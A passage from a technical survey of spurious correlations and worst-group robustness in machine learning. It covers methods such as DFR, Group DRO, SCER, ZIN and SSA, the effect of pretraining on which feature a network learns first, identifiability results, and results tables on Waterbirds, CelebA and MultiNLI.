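*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tested a case where only one of the two minority groups is empty, using coloured digits. All the digits in one class had the same colour, and they made up 50% of the training data. Digits in the other class made up the rest, with 10% in that colour and 40% in a second colour. The paper's method, SCER, uses group labels to compute the average feature vector of each group. The difference between the two colours within a class gives a "spurious direction", and the difference between the two classes within a colour gives a "core direction". SCER adds a penalty that turns the classifier's weights away from the spurious direction and towards the core direction.

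| Method | Worst-group accuracy, one group missing |
|---|---|
| ERM | 9.7% |
| LISA (mixes existing examples) | 13.5% |
| Balanced sampling | 16.3% |
| Group DRO | 44.1% |
| SCER | 59.6% |

With all four groups present and colour still matching 90% of the labels, SCER scored 73.0% and Group DRO 72.7%. Losing a group therefore lowered SCER's score by about 13 points and Group DRO's by about 29. SCER can apply what it learns about colour from the class with both colours to the class with only one.

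Separate colour and shape directions could not be computed from group averages if the shortcut were fully correlated with the class. Each class would then have its own colour, so any difference between two group averages would mix colour and shape.

### Making the missing examples

An engineer who knows what the shortcut is can create the missing groups. For example, the cut-and-paste procedure used to make Waterbirds could also put waterbirds on land. D-BAT's unlabelled images of digits with frogs and cats are a simple version of this, since making them requires knowing that each image has two halves.

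Mixing existing examples is easier because it needs no cutting out, but it does not produce the missing combination. LISA interpolates between training examples, and the difference between its 13.5% and ERM's 9.7% in the table above is within the noise.

A manufactured image also needs a label. If someone pastes a 0 next to a truck and labels the image B, they have decided that the object is the core feature, and if they label it A, they have decided that the digit is. A network trained on enough such images would learn whichever feature they chose, with no check on whether the choice was right.

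## Do pretrained models still learn the shortcut first?

Most published results on Waterbirds and CelebA come from networks that were first trained on a large general collection, such as the photographs in ImageNet. This stage is called **pretraining**. Engineers then usually give the network a new last layer and continue training it on their own smaller dataset, which is called **fine-tuning**. A pretrained network may already respond to both birds and backgrounds before it sees any Waterbirds image. If so, the order in which it learns the two matters less than how strongly each one appears in its features and which one the new last layer uses first.

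The linear model with two features covers the simplest case, where the pretrained layers stay fixed and only the last layer trains. The scales of its two features are then the strengths of the bird and the background in the pretrained features. On Waterbirds, the first training step misclassifies the minority examples only if the background is more than about 5% stronger than the bird. With the same training images, the error set after that step is exactly the minority groups if pretraining leaves the bird half as strong as the background, and empty if it makes them equally strong. The condition that Fazla and Hashemi derived also depends on feature strengths at the start of training, so pretraining can change whether it holds.

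*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* directly measures such a reversal. An 18-layer image network learned to tell dogs from cats in a dataset with a shortcut. From a random start, the shortcut was more available than the true label, both early and late in training, and the network's predictions followed the shortcut. With ImageNet pretraining, the true label was more available throughout, and the predictions followed it more. ImageNet contains photographs of dogs and cats, so the network had already learned the core feature during pretraining. This is one small experiment, but it measures which feature is more available early in training, and group inference depends on that.

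### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether a network that relies on the shortcut still represents the core feature. Their method, DFR, has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on the whole training set, without group labels.
2. Discard its last layer and use the rest to compute a feature vector $z_i$ for each held-out image.
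3. Take equally many held-out images from each group and fit a new linear classifier to their features.
4. Repeat step 3 on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

With two classes labelled $\pm1$ and $m$ balanced images, step 3 minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w^\top z_i}\big)+\lambda\,\|w\|_1 .$$

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps because there are more features than images. On Waterbirds, the smallest validation groups have 133 images each, so a balanced subset has 532. Only the penalty's strength $\lambda$ needs tuning.

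The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues list.

| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 86.7% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 81.1% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 72.6% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.3% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Only the last layer changed between the ERM and DFR columns, so the ERM network's features already contained much of the information it needed. However, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

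They also fine-tuned networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it was about 94% for all three networks, including the one trained only on matching backgrounds. They found that a network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A network that recognises birds well will therefore still misclassify a minority image if the background contributes more to the score than the bird does.

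This fits the assumption behind Just Train Twice better than it may seem to, because the method uses only the first model's predictions. The features can also represent the bird, as long as the last layer gives the bird too little weight.

The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence about what ERM learns, because ImageNet pretraining may have supplied the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests on stacked images by training a 20-layer network from scratch. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 (the shortcut), and the bottom half (the core feature) showed one of a harder pair of digits, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the halves matched in 95% or 99% of training images, a refitted linear classifier recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut. When they always matched, worst-group accuracy was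 0% before refitting. Refitting still recovered the digits and clothes well, but not the cars and trucks.

Last-layer retraining can therefore fail when the core feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut and the data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* points out that DFR, a last-layer retraining method, needs the network to learn both features, and that this assumption has as little theoretical justification as the assumption that the shortcut is learned first. In the setting the paper analyses, the shortcut competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it.

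Networks can also lose the core feature in their later layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) fine-tuned several vision models on images with artificial shortcuts and found that the earlier blocks of layers mostly encoded the shortcut, while the later ones mostly lost the core feature. Both effects were spread across multiple layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, refitted a classifier on features selected from all layers and reported significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

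### What fine-tuning adds

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR to measure the quality of a network's features. They compared ERM with Group DRO before and after refitting the last layer of each. They gave Group DRO the true groups and stopped its training at the best validation score.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | ERM, refitted | Group DRO, refitted |
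|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 90.7% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 90.6% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 61.0% | 80.4% | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Satellite images (worst region) | 31.4% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 42.5% |

After refitting, the two methods differed by less than two points on every dataset. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Group DRO works mainly by improving how the last layer weights features. If so, the second stage of group inference may also help mainly in this way, even though it often trains a whole new network.

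They then refitted the last layer of a 50-layer ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning, so most of the information about birds came from ImageNet. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning.

Yet this kind of network does not use that information straight away when it is fine-tuned in the usual way. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network, which also started from ImageNet weights, had a worst-group accuracy of only 6.7% after one epoch, although the type of bird should already have been recoverable from the network's features. This is probably the best evidence that the shortcut-first assumption can hold during fine-tuning, if the assumption is about which feature the network uses first. The rarity of waterbirds may account for some of the errors.

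The network also keeps the core information as training continues. Under ERM, worst-group accuracy after refitting was close to its best within five epochs on all the datasets and stayed there, even where the network without refitting got worse. The stopping point matters much less for DFR than for the error set.

The choice of pretrained model had a large effect. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA. The models with the best average accuracy generally had the best worst-group accuracy after refitting, and there was no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers. The largest pretraining collection, ImageNet-22k, includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. A large convolutional network (ConvNeXt) pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds with ordinary fine-tuning and 97.2% after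 refitting.

The error signal is weak for a network like this. If it misclassified training images as often as test images, its error set would contain at most 27 of the 240 minority images. An engineer could stop training sooner to look for more errors, but there would also be less to repair.

Fine-tuning can also change how easily the shortcut can be recovered from a model's features. On CelebA, gender became harder to recover from the features of many models as they trained on hair colour. This may help explain why, in GEORGE's CelebA experiment, clustering worked much better on pretrained features than on the fine-tuned network's own. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues found no consistent change in how well the background could be recovered.

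### Starting from scratch, ImageNet or CLIP

In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, an early version of their benchmark, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued that pretrained networks prevent a fair test of group inference. If worst-group accuracy rises, the network may have learned the core feature through the method, or it may only be giving more weight to a feature it already had from pretraining. They therefore used the same methods to train networks on Waterbirds from random weights. They also built SpuCoAnimals, a dataset with 42,000 training images that was meant to be large enough for training from scratch.

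The later version of the benchmark returned to using a pretrained model. The SpuCoAnimals photographs come from ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet might already have trained on the same images. To avoid this, Joshi and colleagues used a 50-layer network from CLIP, a family of models trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in both versions.

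| Method | Waterbirds, from scratch | Waterbirds, ImageNet | SpuCoAnimals, from scratch | SpuCoAnimals, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 23.5% | 80.1% | 9.5% | 39.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 15.7% | 83.1% | 11.8% | 57.4% |
| EIIL | 45.5% | 83.5% | 12.9% | 64.9% |
| SPARE | 50.6% | 91.6% | 31.2% | 61.6% |
| DFR | 50.8% | 90.6% | 42.6% | 66.5% |
| Group balancing with true groups | 50.6% | 88.1% | 41.1% | 69.9% |

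When the network was trained from scratch on Waterbirds, even balancing with the true groups did no better than guessing. The network could learn the background from 4,795 images but not the difference between waterbirds and landbirds, so perfect group inference would not have helped. With pretraining, group inference only has to shift weight onto features the network already has.

SpuCoAnimals is the more informative comparison, because the networks could learn something about the animals from scratch. When they were trained that way, Just Train Twice improved on ERM by 2 points and EIIL improved on it by 3, compared with 18 and 26 points when the network came from CLIP. Pretraining seems to have made these methods look much better, but the setups also differed in other ways. The early version used a smaller, 18-layer network. Its validation set had only about 25 minority images per class,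 which makes tuning unreliable, while the later validation set was balanced.

Joshi and colleagues also used CLIP to label the backgrounds in SpuCoAnimals, by matching each photograph to captions that named backgrounds such as "grass" or "lake". Starting from a CLIP network avoids the ImageNet leak, but that network is related to the model that labelled the backgrounds, so it can probably already recognise the shortcut.

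### Language models

Izmailov and colleagues made similar measurements on MultiNLI, where the label is the relation between two sentences and negation words are the shortcut. They used BERT and the more advanced DeBERTa, both language models pretrained on large collections of text. Before and after fine-tuning, they refitted the last layer to predict either the relation or the presence of negation. The scores are worst-group accuracies, and guessing would give 33% for the relation and 50% for negation.

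| Model | Relation, before | Negation, before | Relation, after | Negation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 37.4% | 69.9% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| BERT, large | 34.4% | 57.6% | 76.6% | 81.0% |
| DeBERTa, base size | 58.5% | 77.0% | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| DeBERTa, large | 61.8% | 66.4% | 84.8% | 68.3% |

Before fine-tuning, a linear classifier could recover negation from BERT's features but could barely do better than guessing on the relation, so the shortcut had a head start. In DeBERTa, both were recoverable from the beginning, and a robust method had less to repair. Without refitting, the large DeBERTa model had a worst-group accuracy of 81.2%, compared with 66.1% for the smaller BERT.

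A BERT network trained from random weights was more one-sided still. Its worst-group accuracy was 94.9% for negation but only 45.4% for the relation.

These measurements were taken only before and after fine-tuning, so they don't show when during training the errors best identify the minority examples. A direct test would measure the precision and recall of the error set every few hundred steps.

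The best available clue about how to produce a biased language model comes from varying the penalty on large weights while fine-tuning BERT.

| Weight penalty | Worst group, as trained | Relation, refitted | Negation, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 74.6% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 39.9% | 66.0% |

At a penalty of 3, negation was easier to recover than without a penalty, but the relation was harder to recover and the model did much worse on the worst group. Such a model might be a useful identification model, although Izmailov and colleagues did not use it as one. At a penalty of 10, the model lost much of both features. An engineer without group labels would find it hard to tell these cases apart.

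The number of fine-tuning examples that contradict the shortcut also matters. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that models such as BERT were robust because they generalised from a few such examples. When these examples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. A pretrained model can therefore fit the minority examples by learning the core feature from them, whereas a model trained from scratch is more likely to memorise them.

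There is less evidence for text that a model's errors identify the right examples. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) added a correction step after Just Train Twice and raised worst-group accuracy by 3.4 points on MultiNLI and 14.8 points on CivilComments. Just Train Twice had evidently left much of the problem on CivilComments unsolved, as one would expect if its error set there divides the comments largely by label.

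*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied language-model agents that learn by reinforcement learning when to search the web and when to run code. The researchers added an irrelevant cue, such as a made-up web index number, to some of the factual training questions, where searching is useful. When the same cue appeared in maths problems, the measure of unnecessary searches rose by 19.9 on one test set and 39.2 on another. They also added code-related cues to the maths training problems. Unnecessary code use changed by less than one point on factual questions like those used in training, and rose by at most 3.8 on another set of factual questions.

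The groups were equally imbalanced in both experiments, but the agents learned only one of the shortcuts. Group sizes alone are therefore not enough to predict whether a pretrained model will learn a shortcut, let alone learn it first.

### Shortcuts that come from pretraining

Some pretrained models rely on a shortcut before any fine-tuning. CLIP can classify an image without further training by choosing the caption that matches it best, which is called **zero-shot** classification. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) tested four CLIP models on Waterbirds this way.

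| Group | Zero-shot accuracy across the four models |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 88.5% to 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 34.6% to 71.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 41.3% to 71.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 68.9% to 94.4% |

Every model did at least 21 points worse on each kind of bird when the background was unusual for it. The models had not trained on Waterbirds, so the 95% correlation in its training set cannot explain any of this gap. Presumably photographs and captions on the web also tend to show waterbirds near water.

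Naming the background in the caption, as in "a photo of a waterbird on land", does not reliably fix the problem. With such captions, *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies of 46.4% for a 50-layer CLIP network and 25.4% for a larger vision transformer. On CelebA, the transformer did better, at 66.9% compared with 53.4%, so a larger model does not consistently reduce the problem.

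A shortcut of this kind is convenient for group inference if it is also the one that matters in the new dataset, because the zero-shot mistakes then form an error set without any training or choice of stopping point. If the four CLIP models made mistakes on the Waterbirds training images at the same rates as in the table's underlying results, their error sets would have a precision of 16% to 30% and a recall of 35% to 60%. Their precision would be far higher than the 5% of a random selection, but lower than the 46% of Liu and colleagues' error set.

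A pretrained model's mistakes do not reliably reveal a shortcut that pretraining did not emphasise. On UrbanCars, one CLIP model had a zero-shot accuracy of 79.6% on ordinary images, 36.4% on images that test reliance on the background, and 75.2% on images that test reliance on the object beside the car. Its mistakes would mostly reveal the background shortcut. Fine-tuning could still teach the model to use the object, since a hydrant or a cow predicts the label in 95% of the training images.

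Pretraining on data without the shortcut offers some protection. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* found that feature extractors trained on clean data were more robust, because the last layers then had to use core features. But later training on shortcut-rich data can undo this benefit, so *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* suggests controlling how predictive the shortcut is throughout fine-tuning.

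### Inferring examples for the last layer

If pretraining has already supplied the core feature, group inference may only need to find a few useful examples for refitting the last layer. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) does this with SELF, a method that holds back part of the data, selects the examples on which the trained network disagrees with an early-stopped copy, and fine-tunes only the last layer on them. SELF came close to DFR's accuracy while using no group labels for the held-out data and class labels for less than 3% of it.

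SELF still relies on a difference between early and late training. If the early copy uses mostly the background and the finished network has begun to use the bird, they will disagree mainly on minority images, which are the ones needed to refit the last layer. But if pretraining has made the bird the easier feature, both will classify those images correctly, and they will more likely disagree on unclear photographs from any group. The paper leaves open how much the exact choice of examples matters, and why refitting on held-out training data improves worst-group accuracy.

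## Can the data alone show which feature is the shortcut, and what extra information helps?

No method can tell the shortcut from the core feature using only a pool of inputs and labels, because more than one explanation of how the data arose fits the same pool. Lin and colleagues prove this and argue that methods without group labels should state the assumptions they rely on. Instead of making an assumption, a method can use extra information, such as when or where each example was collected, a few group labels, or a description of what the label means.

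### Two explanations of the same data

Suppose each image has a binary label and two binary features, shape and colour. Here are two ways such images could arise:

- *Shape is core.* Pick a shape at random. The label matches the shape 75% of the time. The colour then matches the label 80% of the time in the first half of the data and 90% in the second half.
- *Colour is core.* Pick a colour at random. The label matches the colour 85% of the time. The shape then matches the label 80% of the time in the first half of the data and 70% in the second half.

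In both cases, shape and colour match the label independently of each other, so each entry in the first two columns of each process below is the product of two probabilities. For example, when shape is core, both features match in 75% × 80% = 60% of the first half.

| Matches the label | Shape core: first half | Shape core: second half | Shape core: pooled | Colour core: first half | Colour core: second half | Colour core: pooled |
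|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 67.5% | 63.75% | 68% | 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Only shape | 15% | 7.5% | 11.25% | 12% | 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Only colour | 20% | 22.5% | 21.25% | 17% | 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither | 5% | 2.5% | 3.75% | 3% | 4.5% | 3.75% |

The pooled columns are identical. A method trained only on the pooled images will therefore choose the same feature in both cases, apart from random variation in training, and will be wrong in one of them. The two cases are CMNIST and MCOLOR, which is why EIIL did well on one and badly on the other. If someone marks which half each image came from, the shortcut is easy to identify, because the core feature matches the label equally often in both halves and the shortcut does not.

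Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this to any dataset with a core feature $c$, a shortcut $s$ and a label $y$. There is always another process that produces the same pooled data and in which the old shortcut is part of the core. The proof uses the fact that a joint distribution can be factored in any order:

$$P(c,s,y)=P(s)\,P(y\mid s)\,P(c\mid y,s).$$

The right-hand side corresponds to drawing the shortcut first, then a label that depends on it, then the original core feature. If there are several core features, the proof swaps only one of them.

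Anyone who knows that the label is supposed to describe a digit will reject the account in which colour is core, so the theorem does not show that the two accounts are equally plausible. Nor does it show that group inference must fail on real data. Lin and colleagues say that existing methods succeed where their built-in preferences, or inductive biases, happen to be right. One such bias, they say, is the assumption in EIIL, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice that the first model relies on the shortcut, and they warn that this may not always hold.

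The shortcut-first assumption is therefore a guess that the feature the network learns early is the shortcut. On data like these, given EIIL's gain over ERM on CMNIST and its loss on MCOLOR, an engineer who thinks there is more than about a 54% chance that colour is the shortcut can expect EIIL to do better than ERM on average.

### When a majority and minority split is enough

Even if the first model relies only on shortcuts, splitting the data by its mistakes may not be enough for invariant learning. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, assume that the core feature and the shortcut are independent given the label, and derive two conditions that the groups have to meet:

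- *Falsity exposure.* If some function of the shortcut features predicts the label in the same way in every group, that function must be useless for predicting the label.
- *Label balance.* Every group has the same mix of labels.

CMNIST's majority and minority groups meet both conditions. Falsity exposure fails when there are two shortcuts of different strength. Suppose a digit's colour matches the label 90% of the time and a small patch matches it 80% of the time, independently given the label. A first model that uses both shortcuts will follow the colour whenever the two disagree, so its mistakes are exactly the images with a misleading colour. The patch matches the label in 80% of the mistakes and 80% of the other images, so it looks stable and invariant learning keeps it.

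Chen and colleagues tested this on digits with a colour and a patch, where a classifier that uses only shape would score 75%. All the methods in the table except ERM use the IRM penalty.

| Method | Test accuracy, settings chosen on ordinary validation data | Test accuracy, settings chosen on data like the test set |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| True majority and minority groups | 50.7% | 63.9% |
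| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| SCILL, first model uses only the true shortcuts | 61.1% | 70.2% |

With ordinary validation data, using the true majority and minority groups worked no better than ERM. SCILL, a method by Chen and colleagues, sorts examples by the first model's output and keeps splitting groups at the median until a statistical test shows little relation between output and label within each group. It then weights the examples so that every group has the same label mix. They prove that this removes the shortcuts if the first model uses only shortcuts and uses them as well as possible. SCILL therefore fixes a weakness in the groups but still depends on what the first model learned.

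A core feature looks unstable when the label balance differs between groups. On MultiNLI, the ratio of label 0 to label 1 was 2.87 in one of EIIL's groups and 0.17 in the other. Sentence pairs whose meaning points equally to both labels would then be labelled 0 about 74% of the time in one group and 15% in the other. Invariant learning would penalise the model for using their meaning, which is the core feature.

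### Graphs, and a claim to have escaped the theorem

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, reach a similar impossibility result for graphs, which are networks of linked points such as molecules. In their example, the task is to detect whether a graph contains a "house" or a "cycle", and the shortcut is a second piece, a grid or a hexagon, that tends to come with it. They propose two assumptions under which learning becomes possible:

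- *Variation sufficiency.* The shortcut's relation to the label differs between at least two of the settings the data came from, and the core piece's relation does not.
- *Variation consistency.* In no setting are the two pieces equally informative about the label. The intention is that whichever piece is stronger stays stronger.

They say that variation consistency resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but as stated it doesn't seem to. In the table of shapes and colours above, colour is the stronger feature in both halves whichever feature is core (80% and 90% against 75%, or 85% against 80% and 70%). Both processes satisfy both assumptions and give the same pooled data, so knowing that one feature is consistently stronger isn't enough to tell whether it is the core one.

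GALA trains an ordinary model, separates the graphs the model gets right from those it gets wrong, and looks for the piece that graphs with the same label share across the two sets. The proof that GALA works assumes that the size of the core piece is known and that the shortcut pieces in the two sets are unrelated given the label. These assumptions probably provide the extra information needed to tell the core piece from the shortcut.

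| Strength of core piece | Strength of shortcut piece | ERM accuracy | GALA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 77.3% | 84.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 75.7% | 83.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 42.7% | 72.5% |

GALA did well whether the core feature or the shortcut was stronger, which improves on methods that handle only one case. But the impossibility result is about pairs of datasets with the two strengths swapped, and no two datasets here form such a pair. An example would be one dataset with the core feature at 0.9 and the shortcut at 0.7, and another with the reverse.

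### Knowing the settings may still not be enough

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the engineer knows which setting each example came from. It uses a linear model with normally distributed features, in which the core occupies $k$ of $d$ dimensions. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how much the shortcut's relation to the rest of the data changes between settings.

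If the shortcut relates to the label in the same way everywhere, no amount of data identifies the core. If it varies in enough directions, the number of examples needed from each of $|\mathcal{E}|$ settings is roughly

$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}.$$

Halving the variation therefore quadruples the data needed. Their general condition for "enough directions" requires at least $d-k+1$ settings, which is 17 when the core has 4 of 20 dimensions, though fewer can be enough if the shortcut has a simpler structure.

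Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which an exhaustive search finds the core features from a moderate amount of data, but any fast algorithm that did so would solve a problem they assume to be computationally hard. They say this assumption does not follow from known theorems. The result is also worst-case, so it is weak evidence about image datasets, where they expect the shortcut to be easy to isolate. They advise collecting data from more varied settings before collecting more from similar ones.

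### Using time, place or other recorded information

Engineers often lack a clean list of settings but have a date, a location or other details for each example. ZIN, the method of Lin and colleagues, uses such an auxiliary variable $Z$ to work out the settings. It learns a function $\rho$ that assigns examples to $K$ environments on the basis of $Z$ alone, while training the model against the worst assignment it can find:

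$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi)-R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ selects features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone. $R$ is the average loss, and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is the part of it that comes from environment $k$. The bracket is large when $\omega_k$ has a much lower loss than $\omega$ on environment $k$, which suggests that the selected features include a shortcut.

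Let $H(y\mid\cdot)$ be the lowest loss anyone can reach when predicting the label from the information given. ZIN identifies the core features under two conditions:

1. $H(y\mid c,\rho(Z))=H(y\mid c)$ for every $\rho$. Once the core features are known, $Z$ says nothing more about the label.
2. For every shortcut $s$, some $\rho$ makes $H(y\mid s)-H(y\mid s,\rho(Z))$ greater than a positive constant. $Z$ has to expose each shortcut as unstable.

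Lin and colleagues prove that the two conditions together are sufficient, and that ZIN can fail if either is violated. These results apply to models that keep or drop whole features, under some further technical assumptions.

In the example where shape is core, let $Z$ record which half an image came from. Fitting a separate classifier to each half does not reduce the loss of a model that uses only shape, and it reduces the loss of a model that uses only colour only slightly, from 0.423 to 0.413. A model that uses both features has a loss of 0.354, against 0.562 for shape alone, and separate classifiers reduce its loss by only about 0.0085. The penalty weight $\lambda$ therefore has to exceed about 24 before ZIN selects shape alone.

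Condition 1 also explains why EIIL is unsafe. EIIL gives each example its own weight, which amounts to using the example's index as $Z$, so it can split the images in a way that makes the core feature look unstable.

On the simulated data where EIIL fell far below ERM, ZIN reached 85.4% with the time index, and IRM reached 85.5% with the true environments. On house prices, ZIN had an average squared error of 0.33 with the year of construction as $Z$, compared with 0.48 for ERM. Giving EIIL the year as an extra input did not help.

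The engineer needs to know that $Z$ is not a direct cause or effect of the label, but does not need to know the shortcut. On the satellite images, ZIN scored 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate data. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate itself being informative about land cover. In another test, the task was to detect smiling in CelebA, with gender as the shortcut and other facial attributes as $Z$. Worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% with one attribute, no better than ERM, and 67.3% with seven. One of the seven was high cheekbones, which smiling probably makes more visible, so the condition may not hold strictly even there. Nobody can verify Condition 1 from the data without already knowing the core feature.

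### Spreading a few group labels

An engineer who does know the shortcut can label it in a small sample and let a model guess the rest. This is the approach of Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, or SSA, which has four steps:

1. Split the group-labelled images into one half for training and one for checking.
2. Train a network to predict the spurious attribute from the training half, and also from unlabelled images on which the network is already confident, treating its own predictions as labels.
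3. Raise the confidence threshold for the larger groups, so that each group contributes about the same number of images to step 2.
4. Use the network's guesses for the whole training set as groups for Group DRO.

Step 3 matters because a network becomes confident about majority images sooner. On CelebA with 5% of the validation set labelled, adjusting the thresholds raised the share of blond men among the confident images that the network trained on from 0.7% to 29.5%.

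| Share of the validation set with group labels | 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, Waterbirds | 89.0% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 87.1% |
| SSA, CelebA | 89.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 86.7% |

Group DRO with every training label scored 89.2% and 88.5%. In the 10% setting on Waterbirds, SSA learned the attribute from 58 labelled images, six of them in the smallest group. In the 5% setting, it beat Just Train Twice by 11 points on Waterbirds and 4.5 points on CelebA with the same labels. This is good evidence that even a very small labelled set is better used for training than for tuning alone.

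The guesses don't have to be very accurate. With 10% of the CelebA labels, the network recognised 83.6% of blond men as men and 95.1% of blond women as women. If those rates hold across the training set, only about half of the images in its "blond men" group are blond men, but that is still far more than the 9.4% in the error set of Just Train Twice.

SSA makes no assumption about what a network learns first, but somebody has to know the shortcut in advance and label it in a sample that includes minority examples. The paper acknowledges that SSA still needs these labels.

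### Asking people or language models to name the shortcut

The remaining option is to infer the likely shortcut from the meaning of the task. People have always done this informally. On MultiNLI, for example, Chen and colleagues' first model for SCILL used hand-crafted features of sentence structure, so someone had already named the likely shortcuts.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the process for text. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that are common but "not logically necessary" for the task. It writes each one as a short rule that a computer can run, such as whether the text contains a certain word. The next stages remove weak candidates:

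- A statistical test checks whether the rule predicts a label, and repeats the check on held-out data.
- A screening test looks at examples where the pattern is present but the true label disagrees with it, and checks whether the classifier still tends to give the label that the pattern suggests.
- A language model edits the text to remove the pattern without changing its meaning, and the classifier's confidence in that label has to fall.

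The surviving rules define groups for DFR, the method that refits the last layer. With these groups, DFR reached 70.1% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, the same as with hand-made labels. On MultiNLI, nine of ten candidate patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related language model. Accuracy on HANS, a test set in which sentences share many words without one implying the other, rose by up to 12.6 points. On sentiment classification, the pipeline found no pattern that the classifier relied on, and correcting for the candidate patterns anyway did not help.

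The impossibility theorem does not rule out this approach, because the approach uses information that the pooled data lack. The language model encodes roughly what it means for one sentence to contradict another, so it can classify the word "never" as not part of that meaning. The engineer has to trust this classification, and UNMASK can only find shortcuts that a short rule can describe.

Images are harder because they first have to be described in words. *BiasEdit* (2026) uses a vision-language model to extract keywords from each image, then a statistical test to find the keywords most strongly associated with a class. The paper notes that rare attributes can mislead one of its criteria. *SPELUNKA* (2026) similarly uses captions and language models to audit vision-language models for unexpected associations.

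Naming possible shortcuts also produces too many candidates. In *Bias Beyond Demographics* (2025), a language model reading image captions proposed 12,848 attributes that might cause bias. A scoring step cut these to 3,857, which the author then checked by hand. *PRISM* (2025) points out that finding the shortcuts for an arbitrary task takes prior knowledge or an outside dataset, which are not always available.

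Knowing the shortcut's correct name may not be enough either. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested methods that adjust a frozen pretrained model's features after a language model names the shortcut. On UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, these methods did worse than an ordinary linear classifier on the same features, even when given the true descriptions of both shortcuts. At least part of the problem was therefore how the methods used the names. The paper's own alternative needs neither shortcut labels nor a language model, and *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) also looks for shortcut directions in a frozen model without shortcut labels. Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that such methods still need some other reason for calling a direction a shortcut.

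### Checks before trusting inferred groups

A check that uses only the training images and labels cannot confirm that the model learns the shortcut first, because it would give the same result whether the feature learned first is the shortcut or the core feature. It can still catch some bad groups.

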